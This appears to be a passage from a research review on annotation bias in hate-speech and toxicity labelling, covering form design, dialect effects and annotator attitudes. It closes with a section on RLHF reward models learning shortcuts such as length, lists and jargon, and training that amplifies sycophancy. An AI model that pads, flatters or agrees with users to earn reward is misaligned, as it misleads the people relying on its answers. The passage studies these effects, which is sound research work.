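| A: both categories on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

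The team suspects that form A is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. It produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have made them think more about the difference. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In forms D and E, annotators applied each label less often when it came in the second pass. This would be consistent with fatigue, which the team did not test directly.

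The labels for individual tweets also differed between forms. The team compared the most common label for each tweet between pairs of forms, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. But different people filled in each form, and the team did not repeat any form with a second set of people, so some of this disagreement would probably have appeared even if the form had stayed the same.

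The team then trained BERT separately on the labels from each form, using 2,250 of the tweets, and tested each model on the other 750. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive and on negative examples. On test labels from all five forms together, balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% (form A) to 80.2% (form C) for offensive language, and from 68.1% (form C) to 70.4% (form B) for hate speech. No form was clearly the best. For hate speech, the five models agreed with one another more than the labels did, with alphas between 0.75 and 0.84, as one would expect if much of the disagreement in the labels was random.

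Models did not score higher on test labels collected with the same form as their training labels. If a form had tied hate speech to certain words, its model should have scored higher on that form's labels, as NLI models do with annotation artifacts. The result shows no sign of such a link, though a small one could have gone unnoticed with so few tweets. Kern and colleagues demonstrate a shift in overall rates, but they did not check whether it was larger for particular words or for tweets in African American English (AAE).

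### The quickest way through the form

In an earlier experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*) had 1,007 annotators label the same 20 tweets, using questions that depended on the previous answer. The rates below are as Kern and colleagues report them.

| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One question: hate speech, offensive language or neither | 41.3% | 40.0% |
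| Hate speech first; offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first; hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Annotators can finish a tweet by answering "yes" to the first question on the second form, which starts with hate speech, or "no" to the first question on the third, which starts with offensive language. Annotators in a hurry would therefore report more hate speech on the second form, and the rates differ in that direction. But the order of the questions could have had this effect even on annotators who took their time. The experiment shows another shift in overall rates, but 20 tweets are too few to compare words or groups.

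*Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) describes a labelling form that annotators used, on which "not hateful" ends the questions about a comment and "hateful" leads to several more. Survey research suggests that such a form would produce too few "hateful" labels, but nobody measured the effect in this case.

The order of the texts also matters. Eckman, Beck and colleagues report in their 2022 slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, that annotators in the 20-tweet experiment labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets and 33% after more hateful ones. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described a similar contrast, giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. Labels can also move closer to the previous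 one. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear signs in three datasets that labels shifted either towards or away from the label of the preceding item. Tiredness or boredom may also change labels gradually over a longer session. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which annotators flagged fewer tweets as they went on.

These effects mostly become random error if each annotator sees the texts in a different random order, but a fixed order makes them systematic and could even create a spurious correlation. For example, if the tweets from one search term always came after especially hateful ones, annotators might judge them too leniently, and the term would then predict a harmless label.

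### Definitions and missing answers

A guideline can tie words to a label directly. The *HateDay* (2024) guideline, written for a dataset of tweets from a single day, counts posts with profanity as offensive even if they attack nobody. The tutorial that Kern and colleagues used gives a cheerful tweet about a new apartment as an example of offensive language because it contains a swear word. An annotator who follows such a rule will label "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive, even if they know AAE well. The label is correct if "offensive" means that some readers might object to the wording. But if a developer uses the same labels to train a filter for harmful posts, the link between swearing and the label becomes spurious and biases the filter against groups who swear casually.

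Guidelines can also change how much groups of annotators differ. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), people from four demographic backgrounds labelled arguments in the same documents under four guidelines, and the gaps between the groups varied widely with the guideline. The labels shifted unevenly across groups of annotators, rather than across groups of people who wrote the texts or appear in them.

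Many forms have no "don't know" option, so an annotator who is unsure must guess. Adding the option may change little. Eckman and colleagues report that in the 20-tweet experiment, half of the annotators had the option, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. They also describe a project on relations between entities in text that let annotators mark labels as uncertain, which distinguished guesses from other labels. Annotators used the mark more often in some genres, and the model performed poorly on the same genres.

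Guesses distort labels most when annotators all guess the same way. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that volunteers sorting images of galaxies into two types tended to choose one of them, FRII, whenever they were uncertain. As a result, faint galaxies often received unanimous FRII labels, so faintness became a clue to the label and the high agreement hid the volunteers' doubts. Annotators labelling tweets in a dialect they find hard to follow could do the same if they treat "offensive" as the safe choice.

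A list of answers also affects which answers people think of. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (Yung and Demberg, 2024) compares two ways of asking workers how neighbouring passages relate, for example whether the second gives a result of the first or simply adds to it. In an earlier project, workers had typed a connecting phrase and then picked a less ambiguous one from a short list. Yung and Demberg had workers label the same 6,500 or so items by choosing from 28 phrases. Overall, the typed answers fell under "result" and "conjunction" (simple addition) twice as often as those chosen from the full list. With the full list, about ten workers gave an average of 6.3 different labels per item, compared with 4.3 when they typed, and the most popular label's share was 40% rather than 51%. Seeing the list apparently made workers think of rarer relations, so the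 higher agreement among typed answers does not necessarily make typing the better method.

The best evidence that a form's effect can depend on the text comes from the same kind of task. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) compared two forms on 1,200 sentence pairs from novels, Wikipedia, news and European Parliament speeches. On one form, workers inserted a connecting phrase. On the other, they wrote a question that one sentence raises and the other answers. In the speeches, 36% of the relations labelled "conjunction" with the question form were labelled "result" with the phrase form. Workers often chose the phrase "considering this" for the speeches, but not for the other genres. A model trained on labels from one form could therefore learn to associate political speech with a label that the other form would not have produced.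 The question form seems to be at fault here, because it had no question for a conclusion that rests on the speaker's own belief.

The phrase form caused other errors. One sentence in the data contains the words "a semiconductor junction is created". Many workers inserted "as a result", which fits naturally inside that sentence, although they were supposed to describe its relation to the next one. Pyatkin and colleagues suspect that many "result" labels arose this way. They also found that a classifier transferred less well between the two forms than between genres. This contrasts with the BERT models for hate speech, possibly because the two discourse forms differ much more than the five hate speech forms, which arranged the same two questions in different ways.

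### Language models filling in the form

A language model doesn't get tired or skip questions to finish early, but its labels depend on the form too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models, among them GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, label the same 3,000 tweets. They used 12 forms, combining three choices:

- asking about the two categories separately, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first
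- showing one tweet at a time or six
- asking for labels alone or for labels with a confidence score.

They ran each combination three times with the same definitions, collecting about 756,000 labels for each category. Median kappa agreement was 0.91 when they repeated a form with the same model and 0.76 when they changed the form. Across all combinations of model and form, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. Averaged over the forms, GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6% of tweets and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8%.

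The effects of a form varied between models. Showing six tweets at once lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by 5.9 percentage points on average, but it raised the rate of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for confidence scores also changed the labels. The scores predicted whether a model would repeat its own label better than they predicted whether people would agree with it.

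Across the forms without confidence scores, the standard deviation of the models' label rates was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for the human annotators in the 2023 experiment. Asking about both categories together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7. These comparisons are loose because the people and the models used different forms. For instance, people could tick one box and leave the other, while the models had to give an answer for each category.

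Reiter and colleagues measured overall rates. They did not compare words, dialects or target groups, or train classifiers on the labels. They point out that a labelling form distorts comparisons between groups unless it affects every group equally. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three models on six tasks, found shifts that depend on the label. Some models avoided harmful labels and others overused them, and on a political stance task all three moved strong judgements towards neutral.

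### Correcting a suggested label

To save money, researchers often have a model suggest labels and ask people to correct them. People tend to stay close to a suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using 410 crowdworkers and two collections of quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. Without suggestions, the majority labels included an average of 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's choices, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form displayed them. The workers who saw suggestions were no faster, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

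GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Anyone who tested GPT-4 against the labels made with its suggestions would have overrated it.

The change was uneven across themes. Annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them, which turned it from the rarest reason for getting vaccinated into one of the more common ones. The model bases its suggestions on clues in the text, so anchoring can carry its reliance on those clues into the labels. If a model wrongly flags AAE and annotators accept its suggestions, the new labels will contain the same group bias. Schroeder and colleagues did not test for this, since they compared themes and not the wording of the quotes or the speakers' groups.

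In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports, some with errors planted by the researchers. People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits but only 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions. They rejected fewer figures if they had to type in the right one, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Judging tweets is a different task, but if the same pattern holds, reviewers will remove a model's obvious errors and miss those that take special knowledge to notice, such as an offensive label on a harmless phrase in a dialect they don't speak.

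## How annotators' identity and beliefs shape the labels

Annotators who don't know African American English (AAE) can mistake harmless phrases for insults. Labels can also depend on an annotator's politics, attitude to swearing or beliefs about race. Researchers have studied these influences mainly in toxicity and hate speech data, where readers can disagree about whether a post is friendly or insulting.

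### Dialect and the "offensive" label

Sap and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets in its test data. They also measured how closely dialect and labels were linked in that data, using the roughly 25,000 tweets found with Hatebase terms (the Hatebase tweets below) and about 100,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues. Neither collection included its writers' race or dialect, so the team estimated dialect with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. The model uses census data to learn which words are typical of areas where particular racial groups live, and gives each tweet a probability of being in AAE.

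| Collection | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase tweets | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Hatebase tweets | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Hatebase tweets | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Founta | None of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that the AAE probability accounts for about 18% of the variation in whether a tweet is labeled "offensive". To check whether a single word was responsible, the team left out the tweets containing each word in turn. Almost all the correlations persisted. The exception was the correlation for "hateful" in Founta and colleagues' data, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when the team left out tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a". Many African Americans use this form among themselves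 as a friendly term.

These correlations could come from how the tweets were collected as well as from annotators who misread the dialect. They could also overstate the role of dialect, because the dialect model relies on the words in a tweet, and some of those words may lead annotators to choose "offensive" even when the writer doesn't speak AAE.

Classifiers trained on the two collections learned the link. The one trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets had a false positive rate for "abusive" of 26.0% in AAE and 4.5% in white-aligned English, and the disparity was similar for the Hatebase tweets. The classifiers also missed a larger share of the offensive tweets in white-aligned English. The one trained on the Hatebase tweets missed 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, but only 1.1% of such tweets in AAE. Its overall accuracy was nevertheless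 higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have thought that it worked better for AAE speakers. Accuracy was probably higher for AAE because so many of the AAE tweets in this collection have the "offensive" label.

Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on tweets without toxicity labels. The classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. They repeated the test on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so they did not need the dialect model. The averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. A smaller gap is expected because many African Americans do not tweet in AAE. Both comparisons again assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group.

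### Telling annotators the dialect

To isolate the effect of labelling, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two collections. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with a note on its author's likely race. Each tweet received five judgments in each condition. The table gives the results for AAE tweets, where the mean counts "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

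| Question | Information shown | Yes | Maybe | No | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 0.55 |
| Offensive to anyone? | Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone? | Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | Tweet only | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 0.33 |
| Offensive to you? | Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% | 0.30 |
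| Offensive to you? | Likely race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 0.25 |

All three sets of workers judged the same tweets, so how the tweets were collected cannot explain the differences. The workers' own reactions changed by a statistically significant amount when they saw the author's likely race, but not when they saw the dialect.

Besides learning the dialect, however, the workers read extra instructions explaining that certain words, including the ending "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE. One worked example in the race condition was "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", marked as not toxic. The experiment therefore tests a short lesson about the dialect, and a label such as "African American English" alone might have less effect.

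About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no correct labels to compare the answers with. Some tweets may have been insulting, and a worker who excused them because of their dialect would have made the labels less accurate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such priming can feed annotators' biases instead of suppressing them. AAE speakers' judgments of the same tweets would help show whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

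### Tweets that share a word

Davidson and colleagues ran their simple word-based classifiers on tweets by people who mostly used either black-aligned or white-aligned language, as estimated by the same dialect model. They found a gap between the dialects with all five of their datasets. Because black-aligned tweets might simply contain more of the words that the classifiers associate with abuse, the team repeated the comparison using only tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, and again using only tweets with "bitch".

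The ratios below show how many times as often each classifier gave the label to black-aligned tweets as to white-aligned ones.

| Training data and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word | Ratio, "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Hatebase tweets, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
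| Hatebase tweets, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta, hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the gaps shrink when the tweets share a word, and a few reverse. But a classifier can have a ratio near 1 and still treat the word unfairly. The classifiers trained on the Hatebase tweets and on Founta and colleagues' data put almost every tweet with the n-word into one of their two abusive categories, whoever wrote it. This mostly affects black-aligned writers, because the word appears in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones.

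These two words explain only part of the overall gap. The classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. "Bitch" appears in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, the two words would account for about a quarter of the difference. The rest must come from other features, some of which may be harmless parts of the dialect.

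Zeerak Waseem recruited feminist and anti-racism activists to label one of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may have biases similar to those of crowdworkers. But the tweets the activists labeled came from the same keyword search as Waseem and Hovy's, so the search may be partly responsible. Davidson and colleagues also had no correct abuse labels for the black-aligned and white-aligned tweets, so they could not rule out a real difference between the two sets.

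### Racist beliefs, politics and swearing

Unlike these two studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured what annotators believed. It asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their politics and attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swear words, with no overlap. The questions included an established scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. Another scale measured traditionalism, such as respect for elders and established norms.

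The table shows how these attitudes correlated with the ratings. A dash means that the team found no significant association.

| Posts and question | Racist beliefs | Conservative politics | Traditionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black: is it racist? | −0.574 | −0.441 | −0.237 |
| Anti-Black: is it offensive? | −0.513 | −0.374 | −0.206 |
| AAE: is it racist? | 0.089 | 0.076 (borderline) | – |
| AAE: is it offensive? | – | – | – |
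| Swearing: is it offensive? | – | 0.171 | 0.252 |

People with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist, and scores on the scale measuring those beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. They also rated posts in African American English (AAE) as slightly more racist, but the scores account for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. The paper's summary puts the two findings side by side, which can make the AAE effect seem larger than it was.

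The annotators' race mattered less than one might expect. Black annotators rated anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, on a scale of 1 to 5, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of AAE posts did not differ significantly. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate AAE as more offensive than Black annotators did. They point out that Black Americans vary in their attitudes to the dialect and that other people increasingly use it online. To avoid mislabelling AAE, a project should therefore choose annotators for their knowledge of the dialect rather than their race.

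Fifteen posts is a small sample, so the team also had 173 people rate 571 posts. Two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, especially posts with the "-a" form of the n-word. Many of the AAE posts also contained swear words or slurs, so conservatives' dislike of swearing may explain some of the difference.

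Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxicity. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in them. The difference was just short of statistically significant, and they describe this analysis as a pilot.

### Disagreement within a group

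Choosing annotators from the group concerned does not guarantee that they will agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, meaning they use them among themselves with pride or affection. Black annotators judged 100 posts with the n-word, LGBTQIA+ annotators judged 100 with an anti-gay slur, and women judged 100 with "bitch". Six to nine annotators judged each post.

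Averaged over all the questions, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch", not far above chance. In a post saying that women wanted "a lemonade moment", one annotator recognised a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought the post was nonsense. The annotators received no training and found some questions hard, so the task itself may partly explain the low agreement. They were also few and came from networks of AI researchers, so others in the same communities might judge differently.

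The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, both if its author belonged to the group and if not. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score. For the n-word, the two were much closer when annotators imagined a non-Black author, with an average difference of 0.14, than when they imagined a Black author, with an average difference of 0.42. For the other two slurs, the assumed author made little difference to how closely they matched.

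### What majority vote removes

Suppose a post insults a group in coded language, and a fifth of the available annotators belong to that group. Suppose also that 80% of the group's members would call the post offensive, but only 20% of the other annotators would. A randomly picked annotator then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of calling it offensive. The table shows how often the majority of a randomly picked panel would call it offensive.

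| Panel | Chance that the majority chooses "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Five annotators from the group | 94% |
| Five annotators from outside the group | 6% |
| Five annotators picked at random | 19% |
| 25 annotators picked at random | 3% |

Adding more annotators makes the result worse for the group, because a larger panel reflects the overall balance of opinion more reliably. The same happens with a phrase that only speakers of a dialect recognise as harmless.

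Storing the share of annotators who chose "offensive" keeps more information than a single label, but it may not show whether groups of annotators disagreed with each other. A share of 32% could come from such a disagreement or from a mildly rude post that about a third of people in every group find offensive. Researchers need to know which annotators gave which labels to distinguish the two cases.

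The example assumes a gap of 60 percentage points between the group and everyone else. The average difference between Black and white annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* was far smaller, even for anti-Black posts. Majority vote loses little information about groups when they differ only slightly. It loses the most on individual texts that divide groups sharply.

Few projects record enough about their annotators to identify the texts whose labels depend on who annotated them. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of the datasets it covers (78) report nothing about their annotators' demographics. It also found that 48 datasets settle disagreements by simple majority and 27 by bringing in additional annotators.

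### Predicting a person's labels

If demographics strongly shaped labels, knowing an annotator's gender or age should help predict that person's judgments. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, white annotators may label AAE as toxic more often on average, but not every white annotator does so.

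Their model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared these with components shared by randomly formed groups. None of the differences was statistically significant. For women, the F1 score was 62.23 without group components, 62.25 with gender components and 62.41 with random-group components.

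The model already had about 22 labels from each annotator, so demographics may have added little. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested predictions for annotators whose labels were not in the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model, on five tasks that included judging offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. Age, gender, race and education improved predictions for annotators in the training data, although an identification number for each person worked much better. For new annotators, predictions that used demographics were barely better than those based on the text alone.

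Even for familiar annotators, the gain was mostly limited to people with a unique combination of attributes. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those details identify her, and the model can learn her labeling habits without learning anything about the groups she belongs to. Results elsewhere are mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions but annotator ID numbers did not.

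Annotators' demographics can measurably affect their labels and still predict individual choices poorly. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, found that Republican annotators applied the "hate speech" label more often than others. The association between ideology and use of the label was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is detectable in about 3,000 sets of answers but too weak to predict one person's choice reliably.

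### Groups that differ on particular texts

A small average difference between groups of annotators can hide a large difference on certain texts. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language with statistical models that account for how strict each annotator is and how harsh each post is. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but their method discards small and uncertain effects, so it may have missed some.

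The effect of some annotator characteristics depended on the text. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' offensiveness ratings more than younger annotators'. In another, women appeared to give higher ratings than men to posts with slurs about prostitution. Maurer and colleagues argue that majority vote should not erase such differences, and suggest having many women of different backgrounds annotate posts with slurs against women.

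They also found that posts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. The researchers attribute the link to how the project sampled posts and annotators. A classifier trained on the labels could wrongly learn to treat unusual spelling as a sign of harmlessness.

Links between annotators' demographics and their labels may not recur with new annotators. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split one dataset's annotators into two groups with similar profiles, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two panels that both match a population's demographics can therefore give different labels.

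In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) report more consistent group effects. They looked for polarised comments, where ratings cluster around separate points on the scale, and compared polarisation within each demographic group to polarisation within random groups of the same size. Annotators' race had a significant effect in three of four datasets. However, the paper's formula contradicts its explanation of what positive and negative scores mean, so the direction of these effects is unclear. In the two datasets with only five or six ratings per comment, some comments stayed polarised however they grouped the annotators. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis, but many NLP datasets have three to five.

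### Keeping every label or setting one standard

Whether disagreement is worth keeping depends partly on what annotators were asked to do. *Web(er) of Hate* uses Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive guidelines, which set one standard for all annotators, and descriptive guidelines, which ask for each annotator's own view. The paper describes a single label as appropriate under prescriptive guidelines but counterproductive under descriptive ones.

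The main argument for keeping every annotator's label is that researchers can combine the labels later but cannot recover them from a majority vote. With separate labels, they can look for texts on which groups disagree, give more weight to annotators who know a dialect, or try a different voting rule. *Beyond Demographics* also found that models trained with annotator IDs were better at predicting the spread of opinion on disputed texts.

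A moderation system still has to decide whether to remove each post, and recording annotators' disagreement does not settle whose view should prevail. Some disagreements also involve mistakes. If a guideline defines racism clearly and an annotator marks an openly racist post as acceptable, treating that judgment as one perspective among many would carry the mistake into the training data. This is a practical concern because racist beliefs are strongly linked to lenient ratings of anti-Black posts.

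A written standard helps only if it covers the cases that annotators tend to misread. The Hatebase tweets and Founta and colleagues' data both came with detailed definitions, but their labels were still linked to AAE. The instructions in the priming experiment named words that are harmless in the dialect, and annotators who read those instructions called fewer AAE tweets offensive.

A project can set a standard and still keep the individual labels, but using twenty annotators per text costs about four times as much as using five. Publishing annotators' demographics can also reveal who they are, because the unique combinations of attributes that helped Llama 3 identify individual annotators could help a person do the same.

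## Preference comparisons used to train language models

Developers would find it hard to write down everything that makes a chatbot's answer good, but annotators can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect these choices as preference data and use them late in training, after the language model has learned to predict text and then to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict annotators' choices by giving each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

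Annotators choose between whole responses, and the data seldom records why. They may pick a response because it is correct, because it is longer or because it agrees with the user. If the chosen responses are longer on average, length predicts the choice, much as "not" predicts contradiction in SNLI. The reward model can then use length as a shortcut.

### From choices to scores

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

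P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, and equal scores give each response a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. If annotators prefer A with probability p, the matching difference is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose annotators compare many pairs of equally good responses and pick the longer one 60% of the time. To match this rate, the reward model must score the longer response about 0.41 higher, which is ln(0.6/0.4). More comparisons of the same kind would not remove this bonus.

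The bonus for length can outweigh a difference in quality. Suppose annotators would prefer the better of two responses 55% of the time if both were the same length. Its advantage in quality is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 in log-odds. If the weaker response is longer, it gains 0.41 for length, so its total score is about 0.20 higher.

### How training enlarges a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a language model trains on such scores. They study the ideal result of a common form of RLHF, which rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the starting model. The trained model gives response y with a probability proportional to

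(the starting model's probability of y) × e^(βr(y)),

where β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the starting model.

Suppose the starting model writes long and short responses equally often, and both are equally good. A bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a long response by 1.5 for each unit of β. The table also shows the effect of a weaker preference, where annotators pick the longer response 53% of the time.

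| β | Long responses if annotators prefer them 60% of the time | Long responses if annotators prefer them 53% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 77% |

When β is 1, the model's responses match the annotators' preference. With stronger optimisation, the model favours length more than the annotators did.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several responses and returning the one with the highest score. If the scores differ only because of length, the result will be long unless every candidate is short. With four candidates, it will be long 94% of the time. The size of the bonus for length doesn't matter here, so a 51% preference for long responses would have the same effect as a 60% one.

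Shapira and colleagues prove a rule for any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the starting model's responses that show it than among those that don't, where r is a response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. When β is small, this is roughly a comparison of average scores. When β is large, a few responses with very high scores can decide the outcome, so a behaviour can spread even if it lowers the average score. The behaviour's frequency changes little if the starting model shows it almost always or almost never.

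### Length, lists and jargon

Length is a fair sign of quality when the extra words answer more of the question, as they often do when a question has several parts, but not when they are padding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest that reward models favour length because it tends to accompany comprehensive answers. They tested what happens when one feature of a response changes and the rest stays roughly the same.

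The study covered length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs of responses for each. GPT-4o rewrote a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people compared the versions, and their majority choice was taken as the human preference. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference dataset scored the same pairs.

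| Feature | People preferred the version with more of it | Reward models preferred the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Agreement | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

People usually disliked the added length, while the reward models usually favoured it. People clearly preferred plain wording to jargon, but the reward models showed close to no preference either way. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, which makes this preference hard to call a bias in this test. The reward models and people favoured agreement at similar overall rates, but the models' choices differed from the majority's on about 41% of individual pairs.

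Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two responses used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Jargon would therefore appear slightly more often in the preferred responses when a reward model is trained on these comparisons, although people rejected it in the controlled test. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features stand out more when nothing else differs, whereas in ordinary comparisons jargon appears alongside other qualities, such as expertise.

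The study did not compare reward models trained with and without these imbalances, so it doesn't prove that the training data caused the preferences. But further training on pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature did change the preferences. One such run, which covered length, jargon and vagueness together, cut the reward models' preference for longer responses from 60.1% to 45.2% and their preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%.

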